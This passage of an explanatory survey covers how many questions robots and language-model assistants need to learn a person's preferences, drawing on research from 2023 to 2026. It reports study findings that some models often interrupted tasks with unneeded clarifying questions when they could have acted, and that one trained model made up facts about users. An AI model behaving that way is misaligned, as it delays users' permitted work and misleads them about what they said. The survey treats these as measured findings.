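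Such arrangements are unusual, so Jamieson and Nowak also calculated the average number of questions, assuming that every possible ranking is equally likely. Their program takes the items in random order and compares each new one with those it has already ranked, skipping any comparison whose answer follows from the map and the earlier answers. Once it has ranked k items, the chance that the answer to a given comparison with the next item is still unknown is at most proportional to 1/k². There are k such comparisons, so the next item needs, on average, at most a constant times 1/k questions. Adding up 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on gives a total that grows only as the logarithm of n. In simulations with 100 items and up to 100 dimensions, the program never needed more than twice the minimum number of questions.

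The robot needs to choose its comparisons carefully. If it picked them at random, it would need at least 867 of the 1,225 for an even chance of identifying the ranking, because with fewer it would probably miss one of the few lines that border the correct region.

Jamieson and Nowak also tested a version that allows for mistakes, using people's judgements of how similar 100 sounds are. A person may repeat the same mistake when asked again, so the program checks a comparison of A and B by asking about other items that probably rank between them. With a two-dimensional map, it used 14.5 per cent of the possible comparisons on average and got 31 per cent of all pairs wrong. Much of the error came from the map, since even the ranking that best fitted the map disagreed with 23 per cent of the judgements.

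### Rewards that predict every preference

Without a map, the robot has to learn every reward separately. *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) proved how many comparisons this takes. In its setting, every trajectory has the same number of steps, each step has its own reward for every state-action pair, and a trajectory's return is the sum of its rewards.

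A reward is compatible if it predicts the person's preference between every two trajectories. If the person never makes mistakes, any reward that puts all the trajectories in the right order is compatible. If the person follows the Bradley-Terry model, a compatible reward must also give the right probability for each preference. Compatible rewards can then differ only by a constant added to all the rewards of a step. A set of questions is sufficient if its answers rule out every reward that isn't compatible.

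For the small coffee task with ten states and five actions, the minimums are as follows.

| What the robot can do | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fix all its comparisons in advance | 1,225 | 6,125 |
| Choose each comparison after seeing the earlier answers | 215 | 1,072 |
| Learn the exact probability of each preference it asks about | 49 | 245 |

A robot that fixes its questions in advance has to ask about every pair of options, because any two might be neighbours in the owner's ranking. Every other option is then either better than both or worse than both, so only a direct comparison shows which of the two is better. If the options are N state-action pairs, the robot needs N(N − 1)/2 comparisons for each step.

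A robot that chooses each question based on earlier answers can skip most of these comparisons. If the owner prefers A to B and B to C, the robot doesn't have to ask about A and C. The task becomes sorting, which takes at least log₂(N!) comparisons for each step. For 50 rewards, this is more than the 150 questions needed to place each reward at one of eight levels, because eight levels leave many pairs tied.

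If the owner could report an exact probability p, the robot could calculate the difference between two rewards as ln(p / (1 − p)). Forty-nine such differences are enough to link all 50 rewards. Nobody can report exact probabilities, and Drago and colleagues use this case only to prepare for the case where the robot has to estimate the probability.

With perfect answers and several steps, even 1,072 comparisons may be too few, because they only rank the options within each step. The robot also needs the size of the gaps in quality between options to choose between a trajectory with one very good step and one bad step and a trajectory with two middling steps.

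### Leaving one question out

Drago and colleagues proved that with perfect answers, leaving out one needed comparison can cause the largest possible error in the reward.

Suppose the robot has asked every question it needs except whether waiting at the doorway is better than passing the laptop. On a scale from 0 to 100, waiting is worth 99 and passing the laptop is worth 1. The other 48 rewards all lie above 99 or below 1, so these two are neighbours in the ranking. The answers it has fit the true reward, but they fit equally well with the two values swapped, which would make passing the laptop worth 99.

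Drago and colleagues give the error in such cases as the full range of the scale. But they define the error as the distance to the nearest reward with the right order, which makes it half the range, because a reward that puts both options at about 50 can rank either one first. Their conclusion still holds, because this distance can never be more than half the range.

Swapping neighbouring rewards would do much less harm with an ordinary goal. If the 50 rewards were spread evenly over the scale, for example, neighbours would differ by only about 2. But the robot cannot tell how much harm a swap would do, because even perfect answers to one-step comparisons reveal only the order of the rewards, not the gaps between them.

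### Goals that are not sums of step rewards

An owner may mind a second interruption during a delivery much more than the first. A reward that depends only on the current state, action and step cannot express this unless the state records earlier interruptions.

If the goal can be anything, a trajectory's value can't be inferred from the values of other trajectories. With 50 state-action pairs and five steps, there are 50⁵ = 312,500,000 trajectories. Each has to appear in at least one question, and a comparison covers only two, so the robot needs at least 156,250,000 comparisons. Every further step multiplies that number by 50. To avoid this exponential growth, Drago and colleagues assume that the return is a sum.

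An engineer can often restore the sum by adding the missing fact to the state, such as whether there have been no interruptions, one, or more than one. That triples the number of state-action pairs to 150, but learning a value for each pair is still far better than learning one for each trajectory. The robot can also use the sum closest to the person's goal. Drago and colleagues note that this reduces performance only a little, citing a result from Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*.

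### Measuring rewards from uncertain answers

If a person's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, the robot can ask the same question many times to estimate the probability that the person prefers one option to the other, and then convert that probability into the gap between the two rewards. The number of repetitions it needs depends on the size of the gap. The last column of this table gives the number of answers needed to bring the typical error of the estimated gap down to 0.2.

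| True gap | How often the better option wins | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100 |
| 1 | 73% | 127 |
| 3 | 95% | 550 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 3,800 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 550,000 |

Near-ties take the fewest comparisons to measure. At a gap of 5, there is an even chance that 100 answers will all favour the better option. If they do, the robot can't tell a gap of 5 from a gap of 50.

Measuring a large gap in stages takes fewer answers than measuring it directly. Suppose two options differ by 10, and nine others lie between them, each 1 better than the last. Measuring the ten small gaps and adding them up takes about 12,700 answers, instead of 550,000 for the same accuracy.

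Drago and colleagues base their method for uncertain answers on this idea. They arrange all the state-action pairs in a chain, compare each pair with the next one, and repeat each comparison many times. The quality of a chain depends on its most lopsided comparison, which they score as

V = smallest value of p(1 − p) in the chain

where p is the chance that the person prefers the first option. V is at most 1/4, which it reaches when every comparison is an even split. The best chain puts the options in order of reward, so that each comparison is between neighbours. Provided the rewards aren't too large, the number of answers that is enough grows no faster than

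N⁴ × H × ln(1/δ) / (ε² × V²)

apart from constants and smaller logarithmic factors. Here H is the number of steps, ε is the error allowed in the rewards of one step, and δ is the chance of exceeding it.

This is a very loose upper bound. The constants in the proof give more than a billion answers for 50 state-action pairs, one step, an allowed error of 1 and 95 per cent confidence, even with the best value of V. In simulations, the method's errors were far below the allowed limit, so fewer answers would have been enough. Drago and colleagues did not prove a minimum for this case, and the true requirement could be much lower.

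Their method also has to find a good chain, since the robot doesn't know the order of the rewards. It asks every comparison in rounds and drops those that almost certainly don't belong in the best chain. In simulated tasks with 49 state-action pairs and rewards between 0 and 1, this took 300 rounds at the least demanding setting. With 1,176 comparisons in the first round, that could mean up to about 350,000 answers for each step before the measuring began. A better chain could help only a little in these tasks. No gap can exceed 1, so even the worst chain has a V of about 0.197, compared with 0.249 for the best. By the formula, a perfect choice of chain would save at most 38 per cent of the later answers. With larger rewards, a bad chain requires many more answers than a good one.

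### Near-ties and easy questions

Drago and colleagues find it counterintuitive that the best comparisons are between options the person finds almost equally good, and they suggest that this may be a limitation of the Bradley-Terry model. This result also seems to contradict Bıyık and colleagues, whose robots look for questions people can answer confidently.

The conflict disappears once the calculation includes the robot's uncertainty. Suppose the robot considers it equally likely that the fast route is worse than the slow one by 2, equal to it, or better by 2. The owner actually finds the routes equally good, so the answers will split evenly. Each answer still provides 0.32 bits on average, because an owner with either of the other two rewards would choose their preferred route 88 per cent of the time. After 100 answers, an even split leaves almost no doubt that the routes are equal.

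Two identical clips also produce an even split, but all three candidate rewards predict that split, so even a thousand answers don't help distinguish between them. Bıyık and colleagues' rule excludes such pairs, but it allows a near-tie when the size of the gap is still uncertain.

Easy questions are better at the start of an interview. If the fast route is either worse by 5 or better by 5, one answer carries 0.94 bits. It settles which route the person prefers but gives almost no information about whether the gap is 5 or 6. To learn the exact size, a robot must then compare options that are closer together.

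Near-ties also matter to a robot that only needs to know which option in each pair is better. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, studied this problem for pairs of language model responses. Their program keeps a range of plausible values for the reward gap in each pair. Standard methods ask about the pair with the widest range, even if that range, say 1 to 9, already shows which response is better. Zhao and Jun's program instead asks about a pair whose range is −0.5 to 0.5, because either response could still be better. They proved a limit on the number of answers that depends on the gaps in the actual problem, so a problem with few near-ties takes fewer answers.

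Those near-ties can use up most of the questions. A majority vote needs 11 answers to be right 95 per cent of the time when the gap is 1, but about 1,080 when the gap is 0.1. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) reports a similar effect in a simulated human–robot system. To predict 90 per cent of preferences correctly, the robot needed 958 random questions, 563 chosen by information gain, or 413 chosen by a rule called boundary lookahead. When the test left out pairs with a reward gap below 0.08, boundary lookahead needed about 50. Information gain lost its advantage over random questions as the number of reward dimensions grew, and eventually did worse.

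Repeating a question also fails if the owner sticks to the first answer, because 100 identical answers look like a strong preference. Asking 100 different people avoids this but mixes in their differences in taste.

### Rewards on a large scale

The rapid rise shown in the table of answers also affects language models. During training, a model can write new responses for people to compare with others. Earlier proofs of how many comparisons this takes contained a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that this factor makes the guarantees useless for questions with one correct answer, where a good response beats a bad one almost every time.

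Part of the problem was that some methods compare each new response with one from the original model. Once the new model is much better, it wins nearly every comparison, and the results no longer show which of its responses are best. Chen and colleagues divide training into intervals and compare each new response with one from the model produced in the previous interval. The number of intervals roughly equals the range of the rewards, R, so the model has to improve only modestly in each one, much as the chain breaks a gap of 10 into ten gaps of 1.

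They proved that the number of comparisons then grows in proportion to R⁷/ε², where ε is how far the final model may fall short of the best one. This was the first such guarantee without an exponential factor. However, R⁷ is larger than exp(R) for most moderate values of R. At R = 10, R⁷ is 10 million, while exp(10) is about 22,000. If the two guarantees were otherwise equal, the new one would require fewer comparisons only when R is above about 21.

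Chen and colleagues also tested a simplified version on a language model with eight billion weights, with a reward model answering in place of people. After three rounds, the model's responses to new prompts had a win rate of 73.3 per cent, against 73.0 and 72.4 for two existing methods. A separate test supported their explanation of the problem. The win rate against the original model rose from 87.0 to 91.2 per cent between the second and third rounds when both responses came from the latest model, but only from 86.8 to 89.4 per cent when one came from the original model.

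### What choosing the questions saves

Chen and colleagues wanted a model that behaves well, which requires less than a complete reward. In *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (2023), Kong and Yang had the same aim for robots and measured how much choosing the questions helps.

Their robot first explores its surroundings without asking anything. It then shows a person single state-action pairs and asks whether each is good or bad. To choose each pair, it compares possible models of the person's answers and finds the pair on which two models could still disagree most, while nearly agreeing on all the pairs already chosen. In simulation, the robot needed about 70 questions chosen this way to reach a policy within 0.02 of the best, compared with about 200 without active choice.

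The robot chooses all its questions before the person answers any of them, so it saves questions by not asking about similar pairs twice. It could in principle save more by using earlier answers to choose later questions.

Kong and Yang proved that the number of questions grows no faster than H × D²/Δ², apart from logarithmic factors. D measures how complicated the person's pattern of answers can be. For a weighted sum of features, it is roughly the number of features. For every pair, the person's chance of answering correctly is at least Δ above one half. The desired accuracy doesn't appear in the formula because each pair is either good or bad, and once the robot has classified them all correctly, it has no reward error.

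This guarantee depends on having no near-ties. A person who is right at least 80 per cent of the time on every pair has a Δ of 0.3. If the person is right only 55 per cent of the time on one hard pair, Δ falls to 0.05, and the limit becomes 36 times as large. In the simulations, with a fixed number of questions, the policy's average error was 0.005 when Δ was 0.1 and 0.05 when Δ was 0.02.

### Worst cases and ordinary goals

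The minimum of 215 comparisons depends on three strong assumptions: the owner could have any of the 50! rankings, the robot needs the full ranking, and the owner can compare any two options on a single scale.

Changing the first assumption makes the most difference. If the 50 rewards are weighted sums of four known features, at most about 611 million rankings are possible, so the lower bound from counting rankings is at most 30 comparisons.

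Under the second assumption, a mistake counts even if it would never affect what the robot does. Drago and colleagues also assume the robot can show the owner any trajectory without difficulty. A real robot may have trouble producing some trajectories, and could then need longer to reach the same accuracy or never reach it.

People may not satisfy the third assumption either. An owner who cares about both speed and safety may find that neither of two deliveries is better overall. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) allows the person to call two trajectories incomparable, an answer the earlier minimums don't cover.

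None of these proofs establishes how many questions a typical goal takes, because that depends on how much structure people's preferences have. Researchers would have to measure that structure, for instance by checking whether a short list of features fitted to some of a person's answers also predicts the others.

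## Language models that ask the questions, from 2023 to 2026

Reviews, recipes, complaints and advice columns already record much of the structure in people's preferences. A language model trained on such text can guess a good deal about an owner before asking anything, so it has fewer questions to ask. It can also use answers in ordinary words, each of which may carry far more than one bit.

Good guesses could reduce the number of questions the coffee robot has to ask. Without them, it needs 150 bits of information to learn its 50 reward numbers, which have eight possible levels each. Suppose a language model guesses every level from a description of the home and gets nine in ten right, with its mistakes spread evenly over the other seven levels. The robot then needs an average of only 0.75 bits per number, or 37.5 in total. A robot that asks about one number at a time can't reach that minimum.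 It would ask whether each of the 50 guesses is right, then follow up on the five or so wrong ones, for a total of about 64 yes-or-no questions.

One open question can replace several yes/no questions. Suppose an owner might care about any of 20 things and, when the robot asks what matters, names the two most important in order. If all 380 possible answers are equally likely, the owner's answer carries 8.6 bits, which would otherwise take about nine yes/no questions. The owner may also mention something that no designer listed, such as noise. But the robot has to interpret the answer, and it can't learn from "I can't stand noise" how long a delay the owner would accept for a quieter delivery.

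### GATE

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, used both advantages in a method called GATE, short for generative active task elicitation. GATE needs no list of features and no extra training. It consists of instructions to GPT-4, an OpenAI model of that year:

1. A program gives GPT-4 a description of the subject and the conversation so far, and tells it to write a question that is informative but easy to answer.
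2. The person answers in as much detail as they like. The program adds the question and answer to the conversation and returns to the first step.
3. When the time is up, the program gives GPT-4 the whole conversation and a new case, such as an article. GPT-4 then estimates the probability that the person would say yes to it.

The program uses the record of the conversation in place of a reward function. It stores no weights or probabilities for candidate rewards, so GPT-4 has to take all the answers into account again for every new case.

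Li and colleagues tried three styles of question:

| Style | Example |
|---|---|
| An invented case to judge | Would you read this article about mixing the cuisines of different cultures? |
| A yes/no question | Do you enjoy articles about health? |
| An open question | What are your hobbies, and what draws you to them? |

The researchers recruited 388 people and tested GATE on three subjects: which online articles a person would like to read; when, if ever, it is right to steal a loaf of bread; and which email addresses a website should accept, since people disagree about length and special characters. Some participants answered GATE's questions for five minutes, and others wrote a short paragraph about their preferences. Everyone then judged a set of new cases, and the researchers recorded the probability GPT-4 had given to each person's actual answer.

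GATE predicted people's answers better than the written paragraphs did in six of ten comparisons, and in seven when the score also counted how quickly it learned. Yes/no questions did better than paragraphs on all three subjects, although the difference on the moral question could be due to chance. On articles, open questions also did significantly better than asking people to label existing articles. Participants found GATE no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less so. Each method was tested on only 20 to 30 people per subject, so this is moderate evidence that questions help but weak evidence about which style is best.

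The email task shows why a written description can fail. One participant wrote that "an email address should finish with .com or co.uk" and later accepted an address ending in .edu. A single question about an invented .edu address would have exposed the gap. On average, GPT-4 predicted slightly worse with the paragraphs about email than with no information about the person. People may not have a complete rule in mind until they see cases, much as Slovic argued that people construct preferences when asked.

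Questions can also change the views of the people answering them. Li and colleagues tested for this by comparing the final judgements of people who had answered GPT-4's questions with those of people who had written paragraphs, and found no shift. They also checked that participants differed in their judgements. The average uncertainty about a participant's answer to a test case was 0.77 bits, roughly what a 77-to-23 split would give, so GPT-4 could not have done well just by predicting the most common answer.

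### Adding up the answers

GPT-4 is better at drawing out information than at weighing it. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) separates these two jobs in a system called OPEN. GPT-4 proposes ten features of news articles, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance. A statistical model keeps a probability for each possible set of weights on these features, as Sadigh's robots did. The model starts with the widest range of weights for the features that GPT-4 ranked highest.

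To choose each question, the statistical model calculates the information gain from comparisons between two imaginary articles, each with two features, and selects the comparison with the highest gain. Ten features give 45 possible articles and 990 possible comparisons. GPT-4 turns the selected comparison into a readable question with two sample articles. After each answer, the statistical model updates its probabilities with the Bradley-Terry formula.

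Handa and colleagues tested several combinations of questioning and prediction methods, each on about 40 people. Participants answered questions for five minutes, then chose between the real articles in each of 15 pairs. When GPT-4 made the predictions, open questions worked far better than comparisons. But the statistical model predicted better than GPT-4 from the same comparisons, and OPEN's questions with statistical predictions gave the best result. The obvious next step is to combine open questions with a statistical model, but OPEN's model cannot use free-text answers.

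Participants' comments also suggest that tracking uncertainty is useful. One person who answered GPT-4's open questions felt it ignored parts of the answers, "as though it had its own 'agenda'". Another said it kept asking the same thing. *Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (2024) reports a similar fault in an older model, GPT-3.5, which followed up a favourable answer and then repeated its question exactly. To address this, the paper proposes PEBOL, a method that keeps a probability distribution over how much the user would like each item and uses it to choose questions. The tests of PEBOL used simulated conversations.

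Like the earlier robots, OPEN handles missing features poorly. GPT-4, rather than an engineer, lists the features, but the statistical model still treats the list as complete.

### Practice on simulated people

Developers usually train chat models to give a good reply to a single message, which does little to encourage questions. In *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, to ask questions before replying. Training takes many thousands of conversations, so they used language models in place of users.

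GPT-4 first wrote 110 personas, such as the owner of a struggling bistro in Brooklyn. It then wrote an ideal reply for each persona to everyday requests, such as one for a good book. Another model played the persona while Mistral, which could not see the description, asked up to three questions. For each persona and request, the program ran ten conversations and kept the one with the highest score:

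score(conversation) = log P(ideal reply | request, conversation)

The program trained Mistral on the conversations that made the ideal reply easiest to predict, then repeated the process. After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's replies to the original's on 72 per cent of requests. The figure was 65 per cent or less when other models played the personas.

Better questions explain only part of this gain, because the trained model had also learned to make better use of the answers. When the original model wrote its replies from the trained model's conversations, it won at most 57 per cent of the time. A version trained only on the questions lost the ability to reply and kept asking questions. Another version, trained on the ideal replies, began making up facts about the user, because those replies contained details that had never come up in the conversations.

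In *TO-GATE*, Dou and Liu (2025) also used the worst of the ten conversations, training the model to make the best one more likely and the worst one less likely. They report a 9.32 per cent improvement over earlier methods, with simulated users and GPT-4 as the judge.

Montazeralghaem, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, trained a questioner by working backwards from what it should find out. The group includes Boutilier, who had studied how to plan interviews in 2002. They start with a full description of someone's taste in films and delete one fact at a time, from the most specific to the most general. For each deletion, a language model writes a question that would recover the fact. The questioner then learns these questions in reverse order, so it asks about genres before directors or special effects.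 With up to ten questions, training raised the overlap in wording between the recovered description and the true one from 0.40 to 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match. These users were simulated too, and a language model had written their descriptions from film ratings.

Simulated users resemble people more closely on some subjects than on others. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 imitated people well on articles and email addresses but not on the moral question. A questioner could therefore do well in training by learning the language model's habits instead of people's.

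In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) tested whether such training carries over to people. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each, and rewarded a small model for the share of them it recovered by questioning a simulated user. With one question per missing detail, training raised that share from 28 to 78 per cent. When the model could not ask questions, training made almost no difference, so the gain came from the questions.

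In one test, 76 people tried to reproduce photographs with an image generator. Each wrote a request and answered as many of the assistant's questions as they liked, up to 15. People answered an average of 2.81 questions with the trained assistant and 4.90 with the untrained one, and they spent about a minute and a half less on each picture with the trained assistant. The conversation raised the picture's similarity to the original by 0.0160 with the trained assistant and 0.0085 with the untrained one, on a scale where identical pictures score 1.

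This is the best evidence here that training an assistant on simulated users helps real users, but it doesn't show that three answers are enough. The participants decided when to stop, so the count reflects how many questions they were willing to answer. The trained assistant's questions were also about 21 words longer, and the average conversation grew from 195 words to 267, so counting questions understates the effort, as it does with rankings. Similarity improved less than it did with simulated users, perhaps partly because people's first requests were already detailed, with a median length of 74 words.

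### Finding the intended task

In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) measured whether assistants can find out what a user wants done. They treated the user's goal as a hidden state, as Boutilier did in 2002. The assistant could keep asking questions or end the conversation by committing to a task. After each turn, the researchers had the assistant rank 15 possible tasks, one of them correct, in a separate conversation.

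Identifying one of fifteen tasks takes only 3.9 bits of information, so four good yes/no questions would be enough for an assistant that could see the list. These assistants could not see it while asking questions, so they had to guess which details would matter. The simulated user was also vague at first and answered only what the assistant asked. For example, a user who wanted a toy excavator might begin with "I need something to keep him busy".

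The benchmark covers shopping, professional documents and command-line work. It includes 14 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and several developers of open models. The table gives the average share of conversations in which a model ranked the right task first. Random guessing would score 6.7 per cent.

| Task | Vague request | Moderate request | Detailed request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 22.0% | 24.3% | 27.9% |
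| Professional documents | 27.6% | 38.7% | 88.0% |
| Command line | 32.2% | 41.5% | 78.1% |

Dai and colleagues also report that people outperformed every model, scoring 48 per cent. This was in a much narrower test, in which fifty people took the assistant's role for five shopping products, with detailed requests. The best model in that test, GLM-5.1, scored 36.9 per cent, and the typical model about 25. The human score should not be compared with the averages for vague requests, where some models exceeded 48 per cent on one kind of task. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 61 per cent on the command line, and Qwen3.5-35B reached 54 per cent in shopping.

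Even in the matching test, people's lead over the best model is 11 points with a standard error of about 9, so it could be due to chance. Their lead over the typical model is more convincing. Results varied greatly by product. Half of the 14 models always found the right dog treats, but only one ever found the right travel mug. On a second score, which gives partial credit for a high ranking and subtracts a little for each turn, people did worse than every model, perhaps because they took less care in ordering the products they had rejected.

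A further test gives stronger evidence that people asked better questions. The researchers had the models pick the product using the conversations that people had conducted. The typical model's score rose from about 25 per cent to 49.5 per cent, so the models could interpret good answers but had not obtained them with their own questions.

One reason is that the GPT-5.4 models committed early. With vague requests, they typically did so after one to three turns on all three kinds of task, and in shopping they ended almost as uncertain as they began. Longer conversations weren't enough either. Qwen3.5-9B talked for six to nine turns and reduced its uncertainty in shopping by about 1.1 of the 3.9 bits, but it ranked the right product first only 16 per cent of the time and often became confident about the wrong one.

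Dai and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on shopping conversations, with a reward for ranking the right product high. Its score on vague requests rose from 15 to 24 per cent. The share of conversations in which it was both confident and wrong changed more, falling from 53 to 19 per cent. An assistant that is uncertain when it is wrong can ask again or warn the user. On the five products from the human test, though, the trained model scored 27.5 per cent, almost the same as the untrained model's 26.6.

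To check the simulated users, the researchers had 75 people ask assistants for products they had already bought. The assistants found the right product 40.9 per cent of the time with people and 42.0 per cent with simulated versions of them. Because these people knew exactly what they wanted, the check provides little evidence about vague requests. All three assistants tested scored higher when the simulated user's wishes no longer developed gradually during the conversation, so the percentages depend partly on how the researchers designed the user.

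The percentages also come from models that did little or no reasoning, because Dai and colleagues used the lowest reasoning setting each model allowed. Stronger models have appeared since and may do better, particularly if they can reason before each question.

### When to ask and when to act

An assistant can also ask too much. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, tested newer models on three possible next steps:

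- Act if some choice is acceptable under every preference the user might have.
- Ask if each possible preference can be satisfied, but no single choice suits them all.
- Relax a requirement if nothing satisfies the request, by proposing the cheapest change that the user permits.

Suppose someone choosing a flat hasn't told an assistant whether a balcony matters more than a lift. The assistant should ask if the answer would change which flat is best, and otherwise recommend the best flat without asking. If no flat meets both the budget and the limit on commuting time, asking about balconies won't help, and the person has to relax one of the two limits.

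The tests came in matched pairs, in which one small change determined whether the assistant should act. Over 4,320 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra chose the right step 92.6 per cent of the time and got both halves of a pair right 85.6 per cent of the time. Of its 321 errors, 303 came on tasks where it could have acted. Anthropic's Claude-5-Sonnet made 551 errors, 468 of them on such tasks. Both models rarely missed a necessary question but often interrupted tasks unnecessarily, the opposite of GPT-5.4's fault in the shopping test.

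We can't conclude from this contrast that newer models have become too cautious in general, because these tasks stated the preferences formally and left one precise gap, whereas Dai's users began with a vague wish. Scores also depended heavily on how the instructions were worded. On another set of pairs, GPT-6-Astra's score rose from 76.7 to 98.3 per cent when the prompt spelled out what a reply had to contain.

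The rule for acting is also stricter than most users would want. It amounts to waiting until some choice has a worst-case regret of zero, however much effort the questions take the user. Someone ordering a cheap travel mug might prefer a reasonable guess to another question.

Another way to decide whether to ask is to estimate how many meanings a request could have. Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) call this softness in *Let Me Clarify*. An "original" essay, for example, might have new ideas, an unusual style or an unusual structure. In a preliminary study, people largely agreed on which descriptions were softer, and the softer ones drew more interpretations. Their system, Attrify, asks for clarification when its estimate of softness is high. When the estimate is low enough, it writes a short program to score each text, and the user can inspect, accept or reject the program. Thirty-two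 people tried Attrify in an exploratory study.

Softness and value of information can lead to different decisions about whether to ask a question. An assistant doesn't need to ask about a word with five meanings if all five lead to the same choice. But an assistant that writes a scoring rule for later use can't know every choice the rule will affect, so it has more reason to settle the meaning first.

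### When the guesses are wrong

Training neural reward models took hundreds or thousands of comparisons, while people in these studies talked for five minutes or answered about three questions. Such short interviews can work because the language model supplies most of the goal. But the studies with people covered narrow tasks, such as predicting which articles someone would read or reproducing a picture the person could look at throughout. They give no direct evidence that a few answers can produce a reward function that works in situations that never came up in the interview.

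The guesses also work better for some people than for others. If every guess about the coffee robot's 50 numbers is right, the owner answers 50 questions. If every guess is wrong, the owner answers about 193, compared with 150 without guesses. The roughly 43 extra questions are tolerable, but these counts assume that the robot checks each guess. A robot that skips every question it can answer with 90 per cent confidence would ask no questions and get five numbers wrong for the average owner. Most of those errors would affect unusual owners, such as someone who likes coffee cold.

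An average score can easily hide such errors. Training on simulated users may add to the problem, because the questioner learns from a language model's imitation of people. Pranav M R and colleagues cite evidence that the default assumptions of language models that process images include negative stereotypes. A better test would group participants by how well the model predicted their choices before it asked any questions, then report results separately for the least predictable group.

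Showing people the guesses can catch some of the errors with few questions. Suppose the robot has made ten independent guesses, each with a 90 per cent chance of being right. The answer to a yes/no question about one of them carries 0.47 bits. Asking whether all ten are right yields 0.93 bits, because the chance of a yes is only 35 per cent. Asking which ones are wrong yields 4.7 bits. People can check Attrify's visible scoring programs this way, as well as the numbered rules that a language model wrote for the kitchen robot. But they have to read the list carefully, and it includes only the assumptions that the language model writes down.
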